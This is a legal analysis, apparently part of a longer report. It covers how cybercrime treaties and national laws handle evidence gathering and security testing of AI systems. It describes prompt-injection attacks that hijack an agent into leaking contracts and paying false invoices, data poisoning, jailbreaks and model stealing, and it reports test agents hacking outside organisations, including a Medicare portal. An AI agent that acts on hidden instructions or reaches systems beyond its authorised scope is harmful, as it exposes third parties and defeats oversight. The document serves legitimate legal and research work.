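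Under Article 7, police can send an order directly to a service provider abroad for subscriber information, which covers the customer's identity, address and payment details. If the provider refuses, or doesn't answer within 30 days or a longer period stated in the order, police can enforce the order only through the provider's government. States may demand notice of every order and can tell the provider not to comply, on grounds that include harm to their own investigations. They may also opt out of Article 7.

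Under Article 8, a state sends its order to the provider's government from the start, and the order can cover traffic data as well as subscriber information. That government must make reasonable efforts to serve the order on the provider within 45 days. The provider then has 20 days to produce subscriber information and 45 days to produce traffic data.

Prompts and answers are the content of a communication, so they are neither subscriber information nor traffic data. Of the four procedures, only Article 9 covers them, and only in an emergency, which the protocol defines as a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. The 24/7 contact points can then arrange the disclosure of any stored data without a request for mutual legal assistance. Article 10 also offers faster mutual assistance in emergencies. A poisoned model that was giving hospital patients dangerous doses would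 qualify as an emergency, but the theft of $40,000 from the Canadian wholesaler would not. For most attacks on models, the protocol would help investigators find the account holder faster, but they would still have to request the conversation through the old procedure.

Direct orders create a new risk because a company in California may be unable to tell whether an email comes from police in Belgrade. Criminals have already obtained customers' data from technology companies by posing as police with an urgent request. In June 2026, according to the Council of Europe, the Convention Committee endorsed non-binding templates for orders under Articles 6 to 9, and its secretariat proposed a project on verifying orders. Templates help companies recognise real orders, but they also help forgers if companies can't check the sender.

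### The EU's e-evidence rules

Since 18 August 2026, a judge or, for some data, a prosecutor in one EU member state can send a European Production Order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and faces fines of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it disobeys. A separate preservation order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30.

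Unlike Article 7 of the Second Protocol, these orders cover prompts and answers. An order for content normally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but attacks on information systems qualify regardless of the sentence. The issuing authority must usually notify the state where the provider has its office, and that state has ten days to refuse on grounds that include a manifest breach of fundamental rights. Ireland takes part, but Denmark does not. Ireland's participation largely closes the gap that its absence from the Budapest Convention leaves between EU members.

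The definition of a provider may exclude some AI services. Apart from communication and domain-name services, the regulation covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves years of conversations probably meets that test, but a service that answers requests from other software and keeps logs for a month to detect abuse may not, because the company stores those logs for itself. Many attacks on models, including most large-scale distillation, use the second type of service.

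Another obstacle is the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts American communication and data-storage companies from giving the content of customers' messages to foreign governments, unless the United States has an agreement with that government. In 2019, the EU and the United States opened talks on such an agreement. It is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots. An American AI company that receives an EU order could object that obeying it would break American law, and a court in the country that issued the order would have to weigh the conflict.

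### One case, counted in days

Suppose the attacker in the Portuguese bank's case relabels the records on day 0 and deletes the conversation with the chatbot that evening. The chatbot's company erases deleted conversations after 30 days. The bank notices the false labels on day 12 and calls the police, who start every available procedure at once. The company has an office in Ireland, so the EU rules apply if its chatbot meets their definition. The Second Protocol is not in force between Portugal and the United States, but the table assumes that it is.

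| Route | What Portugal would get | Deadline or usual delay | Day of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation through the 24/7 network | Nothing yet, but the company stops the deletion | No fixed deadline; assume two days | 14 |
| EU production order | Account records and the conversation | 10 days | 22 |
| Second Protocol, Article 7 | Subscriber information | 30 days | 42 |
| Second Protocol, Article 8 | Subscriber information | 45 + 20 days | 77 |
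| Second Protocol, Article 8 | Traffic data | 45 + 45 days | 102 |
| Mutual legal assistance | Account records and the conversation | 6 to 24 months | About 195 to 740 |

Only the first two routes are fast enough to work before the conversation is deleted on day 30. Without preservation, an American judge could grant the formal request months later, after the conversation was gone. With preservation, Portugal has until at least day 74 to submit the request, and the company must then keep the data until the request is decided. Preservation therefore makes the deadlines in the Second Protocol less important than they first appear. An Article 7 order that arrives on day 42 can still be used to identify the customer, because account records are kept longer than conversations.

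The bank might notice the attack later than these figures assume, because a poisoned label may do no visible harm until the next training run, which could be months away. If the bank noticed it on day 45, every route would be too late to obtain the conversation unless the company had flagged it. The prosecutor would then have to rely on the account and payment records, the login records in Japan and the bank's old copy of its data. A developer who keeps old dataset versions and checks them often can therefore help a future prosecution more than any shorter treaty deadline could.

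### Sharing evidence of other crimes

Both treaties allow evidence sharing for offences beyond those they list. The Budapest rules extend to any crime, and the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note #13* (2023) includes murder, corruption and the manipulation of sports competitions among its examples.

The UN convention's threshold, a maximum sentence of at least four years, comes from its definition of "serious crime" in Article 2. That definition doesn't require the offender to have used a computer, and it doesn't specify whose law sets the maximum. The natural reading is the law of the requesting state, since that state is investigating the crime.

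The convention's rules on sharing evidence could help in some cases of model extraction. An employee who takes weights with a valid password may not have committed any of the listed offences, but American law punishes trade-secret theft with up to ten years in prison. If the United States joined the convention, it could request evidence of that crime. Germany's basic trade-secret offence would not qualify because its maximum sentence is three years, but the aggravated form, with a maximum of five, would. An AI company's chance of getting evidence from abroad could therefore depend on a maximum sentence that a legislature set without considering AI.

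A country with no offence of trade-secret theft could still refuse for lack of dual criminality.

### The human-rights dispute

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposed the UN convention mainly because of its definition of serious crime. According to Meduza, Russia asked for a treaty against "extremism" and "subversion" but got one that covers hacking and fraud. The critics argue that states can still use the evidence rules to investigate much of the conduct the convention leaves out. Russian law punishes spreading "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison, so Russia could request account data on someone who criticised the war, even though no article of the convention makes that a crime. Human Rights Watch makes the same point about states that impose long sentences for peaceful protest or same-sex relationships.

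People tell chatbots about their health, sexuality and politics. A request for one suspect's prompts could therefore disclose years of private thoughts, which are more sensitive than the list of login times an older request might have produced.

The critics also object that the safeguards are weak. Article 24 requires states to protect human rights and respect proportionality, but it requires judicial review and other checks only "as appropriate" under domestic law. It does not require a judge to approve a search beforehand. Several articles let or require states to keep surveillance secret from the person concerned, who then can't challenge it. Under Article 28(4), a state can order anyone who knows how a system works to provide information needed for a search. EFF fears that governments will use this to make engineers help them get around encryption. The article limits the duty to what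 is "reasonable", which will be defined by domestic law.

The convention contains several protections that its defenders can cite. These defenders include the European Commission, which proposed in July 2025 that the EU should join. Article 6 states that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. When Iran called a vote in August 2024 on deleting that paragraph, 102 states voted to keep it and 23 to remove it. A state may refuse assistance if the conduct is not a crime in both countries, or if helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Under Article 40(22), a state has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. Article 36 lets a state withhold personal data that its privacy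 law forbids it to send.

Under these provisions, the treaty would not force democracies to help punish dissidents. If Russia asked France for a critic's chatbot history, France could refuse on at least three grounds. Article 40(22) does not list sexual orientation, but a country where same-sex relationships are legal could refuse to help prosecute them for lack of dual criminality.

The grounds for refusal don't protect a person whose data is in a state that wants to help. Only governments can invoke them, and two governments that both punish dissent can easily satisfy dual criminality. The convention would give such governments a standing network, a legal basis for requests and a duty to create the surveillance powers in Articles 25 to 30, although its defenders can fairly reply that these governments already exchange information without a treaty. Article 47 also encourages police to exchange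 information directly, and the safeguards in Article 24 apply only to the powers in a different chapter.

The critics' argument about breadth applies even more strongly to the Budapest Convention, which has no four-year threshold. Its safeguards in Article 15 also rely on domestic law. A state outside the Council of Europe generally needs an invitation to join, while the UN convention is open to every state. These membership rules are an imperfect filter, since Azerbaijan and Turkey are both parties to the Budapest Convention. The Second Protocol is a better model. Its Article 14 sets detailed rules on the purpose, accuracy and retention of personal data and on sensitive information, whereas Article 36 of the UN convention requires only "effective and appropriate safeguards" in each state's own law.

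Abuse could be hard to expose, because a company that receives a secret order may be the only outsider who knows of it. Anjum and Abdalla report that the rules for outside groups at the convention's Conference are still in dispute. Propp warns that a UN meeting in January 2027 on whether to negotiate an additional protocol will give Russia another chance to pursue its agenda of controlling information. Until there is some independent check on the safeguards, an AI company can best protect its users by storing fewer of their conversations, though this also leaves less evidence for honest prosecutors.

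## Testing AI systems without committing an offence

Security testers do much of what criminals do, and the records that lead police to a suspect show what that person did to a model but often not why. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that British officials used advanced AI models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also used an AI model to look for flaws in other people's systems, and told it that they were testing defences. Unlike the attackers, the officials had permission and meant to repair what they found.

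To test whether a company would notice poisoned training data, a researcher has to alter some data. To test an agent, they have to send it a hidden instruction. Neither is an offence when researchers use their own computers and a model they may lawfully use, and Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by training the models they poisoned. But the weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so outsiders can test those models only on the company's servers. An agent's weaknesses also depend on the mailbox and payment account it is connected to, which a laboratory copy may not reproduce.

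### What the treaties protect

Four provisions could help a tester. The table shows how much each leaves to national legislatures.

| Provision | Budapest | UN | What states may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act must be "without right" | Arts. 2–8 | Arts. 7–13 | How to write consent and other defences into their law |
| Dishonest intent as an extra condition | Arts. 2, 3 and 7 | Arts. 7, 8 and 12 | Whether to require it |
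| Exception for testing tools | Art. 6(2) | Art. 11(2) | Whether to punish more than the treaty requires |
| Recognition of security researchers | None | Art. 53(3)(e) | Whether to do anything |

None of these gives a researcher a right to test. The treaty offences are a minimum, so a state could also punish authorised tests without breaching the treaties, although human-rights law might prevent this.

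"Without right" is the most useful of the four because it is an element of every offence a tester is likely to face. Who can give permission depends on the offence. Under the Council of Europe commentary, the owner or another right holder can authorise access, and the owner or operator can authorise a test that alters data or hinders a system, even if the system crashes. Interception requires permission from the participants in the transmission. If a shop invites a researcher to test its chatbot and the researcher records what real customers type, the shop's permission may not be enough, because the customers are participants too.

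A researcher without permission has to hope that the state requires dishonest intent for an offence. Neither treaty provides for that requirement in data interference or system interference, so it wouldn't help someone who added false records to a company's training data to show that nobody checks it. It may not help with illegal access either, because the text published by the Council of the European Union allows a state to require "the intent of obtaining electronic data or other dishonest or criminal intent". A researcher who copies one customer's record to prove that a flaw is real has intended to obtain data, even if the reason was good.

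Article 53 of the UN convention is the only provision in either treaty that mentions security researchers. It lists measures that states "may" take to prevent cybercrime, including recognising the contributions of researchers' legitimate activities. A government could do that just by giving awards. The provision applies only to research that domestic law already permits and whose sole aim is to make service providers and their customers in that state more secure. It therefore doesn't cover testing a model in another country. It probably doesn't cover the Canadian wholesaler's agent at all, since the wholesaler is not a service provider.

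### When a testing tool is a criminal tool

Researchers share free programs, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak, that send a model thousands of hostile prompts and record which ones work. A criminal could use either to find a prompt that takes over someone's AI agent, so the tools' developers need to know what the misuse-of-devices offence covers.

The program must be designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, interception, data interference or system interference. A tool that records a model's weaknesses so that its developer can fix them doesn't meet that test. A version adapted to hide its traffic and send stolen files to an anonymous server probably does. Fraud is not on the list, so a kit that only makes agents pay false invoices falls outside the offence unless hijacking an agent also counts as illegal access or interference. A collection of jailbreaking prompts is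 even less likely to be covered, because it is only text and because customers who get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions in their own accounts have probably not committed illegal access.

The author must also intend that someone use the tool for one of those offences. The Council of Europe commentary specifies direct intent here. A researcher who publishes a tool knowing that some people will misuse it therefore doesn't commit the treaty offence, even in a country such as Germany, where accepting a known risk normally counts as intention.

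The "primarily designed" test does not apply to passwords and API keys, so intent is decisive. Someone who collects leaked keys to warn their owners lacks the criminal purpose, but trying a key to see whether it still works is accessing another person's account without permission.

Both treaties exempt tools that are not for committing an offence, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a system, in the UN wording. This protects anyone who builds tools for invited tests. It does little for uninvited tests, because entering a system without permission is illegal access in a state that has not added a dishonest-intent condition, so a tool made for that purpose is made for committing an offence.

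Germany's experience shows why the wording matters. Its version of the offence took effect in 2007 without an explicit exception for testing. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, shut down his German project because of the law. Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that a program isn't illegal merely because criminals could use it, so the law was narrower than the developer had feared.

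### The argument over the UN text

In January 2024, shortly before the planned final session of the UN negotiations, more than 100 organisations and experts, including the digital-rights groups EFF and Access Now, issued a joint statement calling for provisions to stop states from prosecuting security researchers, journalists and whistleblowers for legitimate work. In February, EFF submitted a letter on behalf of more than 100 members of the security research community. Their main complaint was that the draft let states choose whether to require dishonest intent, and they wanted malicious intent to be part of the offences.

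Technology companies made similar requests. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry alliance that includes Microsoft and Meta, was still warning at the signing ceremony in October 2025 that the treaty might criminalise ethical hackers.

The negotiators let each state decide whether the offence requires dishonest intent. Supporters reply that the text follows the Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, and lets any state protect research. Belgium and Portugal are good evidence that states can do so, since both passed exemptions while already bound by the nearly identical Budapest wording. There is also a case against making malicious intent compulsory, since almost any intruder can claim to have been curious. The Budapest drafters believed that mere intrusion should in principle be illegal because it can expose secrets and lead to expensive repairs. An owner who discovers an intruder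 has to investigate and may have to rebuild the system, whatever the intruder intended.

A better request would have been a separate exemption for people who report what they find and do no more than necessary. Someone who broke in only out of curiosity would still have been liable. This exemption would also have been harder to negotiate, because states would have had to agree on whom researchers must tell and how quickly.

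Copying the Budapest wording also has different consequences in a treaty open to every state. Most European parties to the Budapest Convention are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which can review a conviction that punishes someone for publishing unwelcome research. Many potential parties to the UN convention are subject to no comparable court. A government that wants to silence a researcher could enact the broadest version of the illegal access offence and truthfully say that the treaty required an offence of this kind. Although the treaty would not require the government to prosecute the researcher, it would not require an exemption either.

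### National protections in 2026

The real decisions are therefore in national law, and only a few countries have made them.

| Country | Position | Does it cover AI testing? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal prosecutors' policy since May 2022 | Probably, for security flaws; doubtful for bias or harmful answers |
| Belgium | Statutory protection since February 2023 | Yes, for security flaws in systems, if the test is necessary and proportionate |
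| Portugal | Statutory exemption since April 2026 | Yes for access and interception, not for altering data |
| United Kingdom | Reform promised | No protection yet |

The US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the researcher uses the results mainly to make such products safer. An agent that sends out private files when it reads a hidden instruction clearly has a security flaw, but a chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to women is harder to classify as one. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* points out that companies can bring their own civil claims under the CFAA.

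Belgium protects people who test systems without an invitation, provided they act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate to prove the flaw. Since October 2024, they must also send a short report to the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full one within 72 hours. They need the centre's permission before publishing. The protection covers data interference as well as access, so it could extend to a small alteration to a dataset, but poisoning a model that customers use would be hard to describe as proportionate.

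Portugal's exemption for security researchers is part of a decree-law that took effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. It covers acts including unauthorised access and interception (ThaiCERT, *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems*, 2025). To qualify, researchers must not disrupt systems, alter data, use social engineering or phishing, steal credentials or install malware (Woolslayer, *A Safer Future for Security Research*, 2025). They must report the flaw immediately and delete any data within ten days of the repair. They may receive a salary for the work but may not seek improper financial gain.

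Some of these conditions fit AI testing badly. A poisoning test requires altered data, so the Portuguese bank's suppliers could not rely on the exemption if they relabelled a few of its records without asking. It is less clear how the ban on phishing applies. A hidden instruction in a fake invoice looks like phishing, but phishing ordinarily means deceiving a person, and only software reads this instruction. A cautious researcher should assume that a Portuguese prosecutor would call it phishing.

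Sources disagree about who must receive the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* names the data protection regulator, while Woolslayer names the national cybersecurity authority. CyberMaterial's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law For Researchers* also names the cybersecurity authority, and adds that researchers must report flaws to it even when the owner consented to the test. Anyone whose test exposes personal data should probably notify both bodies.

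The United Kingdom is further behind. In December 2025 its security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In a parliamentary debate in February 2026, the opposition proposed a review, within 12 months, of whether such a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The proposed clause covered only unauthorised access, so the review would not have considered tests that impair data. In May the government included reform in its legislative programme. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* notes that ministers had published no draft and might focus on new investigative powers instead. The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts* reports warnings that the plan would protect only a very small section of researchers.

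Germany's justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

A defence also affects researchers differently from an exemption. As Woolslayer describes the British proposal, a researcher whose conduct met the elements of the offence could argue at trial that it was justified. But police could still search the researcher's home and take their computers before anyone considered that justification.

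### Protection stops at the border

An exemption in one country's law does not bind other countries. If a researcher in Belgium tests the French developer's model on its servers in Finland, Finland can prosecute under Finnish law, and Belgium's approval is at most a reason for leniency.

An exemption in the researcher's home country can still help if Finland requests extradition, because a court there has good reason to find no dual criminality when a statute makes the conduct lawful. The American policy doesn't have this effect, because good-faith research without permission can still be a crime under the CFAA even though federal prosecutors choose not to charge it. A foreign request could therefore satisfy dual criminality.

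Dual criminality offers less protection within the European Union, because states do not check it under the European arrest warrant for "computer-related crime" if the requesting state's maximum sentence is at least three years. France punishes simple illegal access with up to three years in prison. A Portuguese researcher who tested a French company's model from Lisbon and met every condition of the Portuguese exemption could therefore face surrender to France. The arrest warrant rules allow Portugal to refuse because part of the conduct took place on its territory, but they do not require it to.

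For a cross-border test, a signed letter of permission from the owner protects a researcher better than the exemption in the researcher's own country. Permission removes the "without right" element of the offence, so the researcher can rely on it in any country that has implemented the treaty faithfully.

### How much research the law deters

In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign, a British group that wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, 80% of security professionals worried that they might be prosecuted for doing their jobs, Computer Weekly reports. The group has a stake in the result, and worrying about prosecution is different from abandoning a project. An American survey published in 2016 by a working group of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration is more useful because it covered what researchers might do. In that survey, 60% of researchers said that the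 threat of legal action might stop them from reporting a flaw to the company responsible.

Prosecutions are rare but have included people who seem to have meant no harm. Daniel Cuthbert, a British security consultant, donated to a website for victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. When no confirmation appeared, he ran two quick tests to check whether the site was fraudulent, and they set off an alarm. Briefly's *UK finally vows to look at 35-year-old Computer Misuse Act* quotes the judge, who found the case proved "with some considerable regret". In Germany, a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password in a company's software, used it to look at a database, and discovered that other customers' data was exposed. A court fined him 3,000 euros in January 2024, and he lost his appeal.

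Neither case involved AI, and there is no well-known prosecution for good-faith testing of a model. The evidence about AI consists mainly of accusations, suspended accounts and lawyers' warnings. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court in a copyright case that *The New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products by prompting ChatGPT until it reproduced the newspaper's articles. The *Times* replied that it was looking for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not sue over the prompts, but a researcher without the newspaper's lawyers might still hesitate to try them.

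*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* gives the most detailed warning. It sorts attacks on machine learning into eight types and assesses whether each violates the CFAA's rules on access and damage. The table shows its conclusions under the narrow reading of access that the Supreme Court later largely adopted in *Van Buren*.

| Type of attack | Violates the access rule? | Violates the damage rule? |
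|---|---|---|
| Evasion: an input that the model sorts wrongly | No | No |
| Model inversion: recovering private features of the training data | No | No |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | No |
| Model stealing: copying a model through questions | No | No |
| Reprogramming: making a model do a different task | No | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model before or during download | Yes | Possible |
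| Software dependencies: exploiting ordinary bugs underneath the model | Yes | Yes |

Under the broad reading, a court could treat a breach of the terms of service as unauthorised access. This made inversion, membership inference, model stealing and poisoning "possible" violations, and reprogramming a definite one. *Van Buren* removed most of that legal risk.

The answer on reprogramming is doubtful. In the paper's example, an attacker sends specially designed images to a photo-storage service so that its image-recognition model solves the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The paper considers this to impair the system's integrity, but not making a model misread an X-ray. In both cases the attacker only sends a query, and the model doesn't change. Under the treaties, neither act changes existing data, and neither seriously hinders the system unless the queries overwhelm it.

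The paper also argues that a broad law deters researchers, whose universities' lawyers read terms of service, but not criminals, who don't read them. It calls expansive terms a form of security theatre. Companies would have more reason to build technical defences if they couldn't rely on such terms.

One of its examples shows what such deterrence could prevent. Two researchers copied the machine-learning model behind Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, and experimented on the copy until they could write emails that got past the original. The flaw they found was the first exploited weakness in a machine-learning system to enter the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Under the broad reading, the copying might have been a crime. But the paper contains no count of projects that researchers gave up, and the number of studies was growing quickly when it was published. The law has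 probably changed which systems researchers test and how openly they report results more than it has reduced the amount of research.

### What an AI company's promise is worth

Many technology companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test their products under stated rules. Several AI companies have one, but the rules often suit ordinary software better than models. In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, but excluded problems with what its models could be made to write. In 2024, Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks that work across many topics, at first only from researchers it had invited.

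*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed in March 2024 that AI companies give independent researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. Under the technical safe harbour, a company wouldn't suspend a researcher's account for testing in good faith. Suspensions are a serious practical problem because a test for dangerous answers looks just like misuse, and an automatic filter may ban the tester halfway through. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI bias, partly because it concluded that the obstacles came from the companies' control over accounts rather than from copyright law.

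The wording of a safe harbour determines how much it protects researchers. A statement such as "We will not sue you" covers only the company's own claims and does not bind prosecutors. "We authorise this testing" goes further, because the treaty offences cover only acts done without right, and authorisation gives the researcher that right. The best safe harbours include both statements.

Even an explicit authorisation from an AI developer covers only what the developer can authorise, which includes attacks on its own model but not on the cloud company's servers or a customer's mailbox. Woolslayer acknowledges that researchers remain exposed to parties whom the policy doesn't bind, although his employer, HackerOne, promotes a standard safe harbour of its own. The developer can also withdraw its authorisation for future tests, so the researcher should save a dated copy of the policy.

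Guinchard (2022) doubts that such efforts will ever produce legal certainty. She argues that engineers and lawyers mean different things by an "authorised" search, and that the technical debate is about whether a test was necessary and proportionate. Her point applies especially to a model that anyone can query, since a researcher may have permission to ask it questions without knowing which ones the owner would not allow. The Belgian and Portuguese laws partly follow her approach, because both make proportionality a condition.

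### One cross-border test, step by step

A researcher at a Portuguese university might want to test whether a hidden instruction in an email could make the Canadian wholesaler's agent disclose contracts and pay a false invoice. The agent runs on an AI provider's servers in the United States, reads a mailbox in Canada and sends payment orders to a bank.

The researcher needs permission from the owner of each system being tested. The wholesaler can authorise tests on its mailbox, its files and its configuration of the agent. The provider's safe harbour may cover the model, but if it excludes attacks through prompts, the researcher should ask for written consent. The bank has no reason to agree, so the test should leave it out. Each letter of consent should say that the owner authorises the testing, name the systems and dates, and be signed by someone with authority to consent. An email from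 the wholesaler's IT department may not be enough.

The scope of the test follows from those letters. The wholesaler fills a folder with invented contracts and connects the agent to a dummy payment service that records orders without moving money. If the agent has a long-term memory, the wholesaler copies it before the test and restores it afterwards, because an instruction left in memory could hijack the agent weeks later. To test poisoning in the same way, the Portuguese bank could let a researcher alter a copy of its training records and train a separate model on them, leaving the working fraud detector unchanged. The parties should also agree when to stop, for example as soon as the agent contacts an address outside the test.

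The researcher then opens a new account with the provider in their own name and tells the provider what it is for. This takes little effort and is good evidence of honest intent. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), an American court found that researchers who planned to use false profiles to study discrimination on job websites would not violate the CFAA. The ruling offers some reassurance in the United States, but it doesn't bind Canadian or Portuguese courts. If the provider's filters ban the researcher's account, the researcher should ask the provider to restore it, since opening another would look like the behaviour of the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation.

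The test email should come from an invented supplier at a domain the researcher has registered. Using a real supplier's name would involve a company without its consent, and might also be forgery in a country that doesn't require intent to defraud.

Despite the precautions, the agent may send the researcher a real contract. The researcher should then stop, record only as much as is necessary to prove the flaw, tell the wholesaler and delete the document. Portugal's limit of ten days after the repair is a sensible maximum for deletion even where a different law applies. The researcher should keep the test log, because a record of every email and response is the best evidence of their intent and shows the wholesaler what to repair.

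If the attack works, the researcher should immediately tell the wholesaler and the provider, because other customers' agents may have the same weakness. They should also report it to Portugal's cybersecurity centre, which Portuguese law requires even for a test with consent. They should agree on a publication date with both companies and leave out the working instruction until a fix is available. Above all, they should never demand money to keep the flaw secret, because that is likely to be extortion. A bounty that the company offered in advance is a legitimate fee.

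Some risk remains, because the agent might forward a test email to a real supplier in Brazil, whose own agent then obeys the instruction. The supplier never consented, so Brazilian prosecutors could ask whether the researcher had accepted that this might happen. An agreed stop rule and a closed list of addresses would help show that the researcher hadn't.

The risk is greater if the researcher uses an AI agent for testing. Muncaster describes a series of cases in which advanced models hacked outside organisations during tests. One of OpenAI's agents got into the Australian government's Medicare portal, and months passed before anyone detected and disclosed it. Permission from the intended target would not satisfy the Australian authorities. The researcher would have to argue that they had not intended the access, which becomes harder each time a developer reports another escape. An agent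 used for testing should therefore have no access to the open internet, and the researcher should check this before the test begins.

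## Closing the gaps: interpretation, guidance or new offences

Existing offences cover stolen passwords, stolen API keys and fraudulent payments well enough. It is less clear whether they cover some narrower cases, such as a web page that poisons a model trained from scratch or an email that makes an agent disclose files. A legislator can leave those cases to the courts, ask the Convention Committee for a Guidance Note on AI, or write a new offence in national law or in a protocol to one of the treaties.

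| | Speed | Legal certainty | Effect on dual criminality | Risk of punishing too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wording | Immediate | Low until courts have decided some cases | Good on paper, but courts may read the same words differently | Low if courts read narrowly |
| Guidance Note | From about seven months to two years | Moderate, because it doesn't bind courts | Better among Budapest parties | Moderate, but a note can also state what is lawful |
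| National offence | Often a year or more | High in that state | Little help until other states follow | Depends on the draft |
| Protocol | Probably many years | High among states that join | Good among those states | High if negotiators add offences of speech |

### Relying on the existing words

According to the Council of Europe's cybercrime office, 134 states had offences matching most of those in the Budapest Convention by the end of 2025. A well-reasoned judgment in one country could therefore guide courts in many others. The Council of Europe reports that participants in a session on AI at its 2025 cybercrime conference concluded that the convention's offences are likely to apply to a range of AI scenarios.

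But courts decide only the questions prosecutors bring them. A prosecutor who can prove that the Norwegian sender stole 40,000 dollars has little reason to add a disputed charge of illegal access over the contracts, so whether that conduct counts as illegal access could stay undecided for years. A government that does not change its law can at least set up a taskforce of police, judges, AI developers and service providers, so that the first court to hear such a case gets good technical evidence.

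In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, Marotta and Madnick (2025), two MIT researchers, tried to measure how well the UN treaty's wording covers AI incidents. They selected more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They chose this period because it included a surge in voice-cloning scams and the final stages of the treaty negotiations, and they wanted incidents from several continents. They sorted the incidents into eight categories, drawing on an MIT catalogue of 1,421 AI risks.

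Seven of the categories then received one to three points on each of four measures: how common the incidents were, how well the treaty covered them, how many countries they affected and how complicated they were. The treaty was rated "highly effective" for a total of 9 to 12 points, "moderately effective" for 5 to 8, and in need of significant improvement for 4 or fewer.

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Treaty coverage (out of 3) | Total (out of 12) | Published rating |
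|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake and synthetic media scams | 33% | 2 | 10 | Highly effective |
| AI-generated impersonation and fraud | 18% | 2 | 8 | Moderately effective |
| Malicious use of AI tools | 11% | 2 | 8 | Moderately effective |
| Phishing and credential theft | 9% | 2 | 6 | Moderately effective |
| Misuse of facial recognition | 9% | 2 | 6 | Moderately effective |
| Harmful AI outputs | 9% | 1 | 5 | Needs significant improvement |
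| Child abuse material and sextortion | 6% | 3 | 10 | Highly effective |

Only the coverage column is about the treaty's provisions. The total also rises when a crime is common or complicated, so it is a poor measure of whether the treaty works. If deepfake scams fell to 5% of incidents, the treaty's score for them would drop from 10 to 8 and its rating to "moderately effective", even if its text stayed the same.

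The scoring also has some slips. Harmful outputs scored 5, which is "moderately effective" on the study's scale, and got two points for frequency where the scale allows one. Child abuse material got full marks for affecting at least 12 countries, but the study's table of locations names only three, plus a multi-region category.

The larger problem is that the study has no category for attacks on models. "Malicious use of AI tools" means crime committed with AI, such as writing better ransomware. Marotta and Madnick suggest that Article 7 could cover break-ins to AI systems and Article 10 could cover adversarial attacks, but they don't test either suggestion against a group of such incidents. Their table of relevant articles omits Article 9, on data interference, which matters most for poisoning.

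The study has other limits that better scoring would not fix. The database contains only incidents that people notice and report, so it may miss poisoned models that show no symptoms. Six per cent of about 70 incidents is roughly four, too few to support much of a conclusion. Some incidents, such as chatbots giving false medical advice, are not cybercrimes in the ordinary sense, so a low score for them doesn't reveal a gap in a cybercrime treaty. Because the convention is not in force, the study could only compare the treaty's text with incident reports. It couldn't show whether police would obtain the evidence or a court would convict.

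Marotta and Madnick recommend AI-specific annexes or interpretive guidance, shared standards for forensic work on AI, and regular reviews by a rotating group of experts. The forensic standards would be useful whether or not the offences change. The case for annexes is weaker for attacks on AI models, because it depends largely on their argument that autonomous AI can cause harm without an identifiable offender. That problem concerns attacks *by* AI, whereas relabelling a bank's data or hiding an instruction in an email is done by a person, who would be an ordinary defendant.

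### Asking for a Guidance Note

The Convention Committee had adopted 14 Guidance Notes by November 2025, none of them on AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025). The Committee can work quickly: the Council of Europe's record of its meetings shows that it received a proposal for a note on election interference in November 2018 and adopted the note in July 2019. In June 2013 it adopted five notes at a single meeting, but a companion note on cross-border access to data, which raised questions of sovereignty, took until December 2014.

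After its October 2026 meeting, the Committee next meets on 3 and 4 June 2027, according to the Council of Europe, so June is the first ordinary opportunity after October to adopt a note on AI. Attacks on AI will have to compete for the Committee's time with other work, including bringing the Second Protocol into force, which *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (Council of Europe, 2025) lists as a top priority. The programme in *Octopus Conference 2026* (Council of Europe, 2026) included sessions on AI's role in criminal services and on AI-generated sexual images, but none devoted to attacks on models.

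A good guidance note would say that hijacking someone else's agent to open restricted files is illegal access, as SQL injection is, and that making an existing model worse through its training data is damage. Both readings fit the treaty's wording. The note should also say what is lawful, which would help researchers as much as the rest would help prosecutors. For example, a customer who only breaches a contract term on how a model's answers may be used has not committed illegal access.

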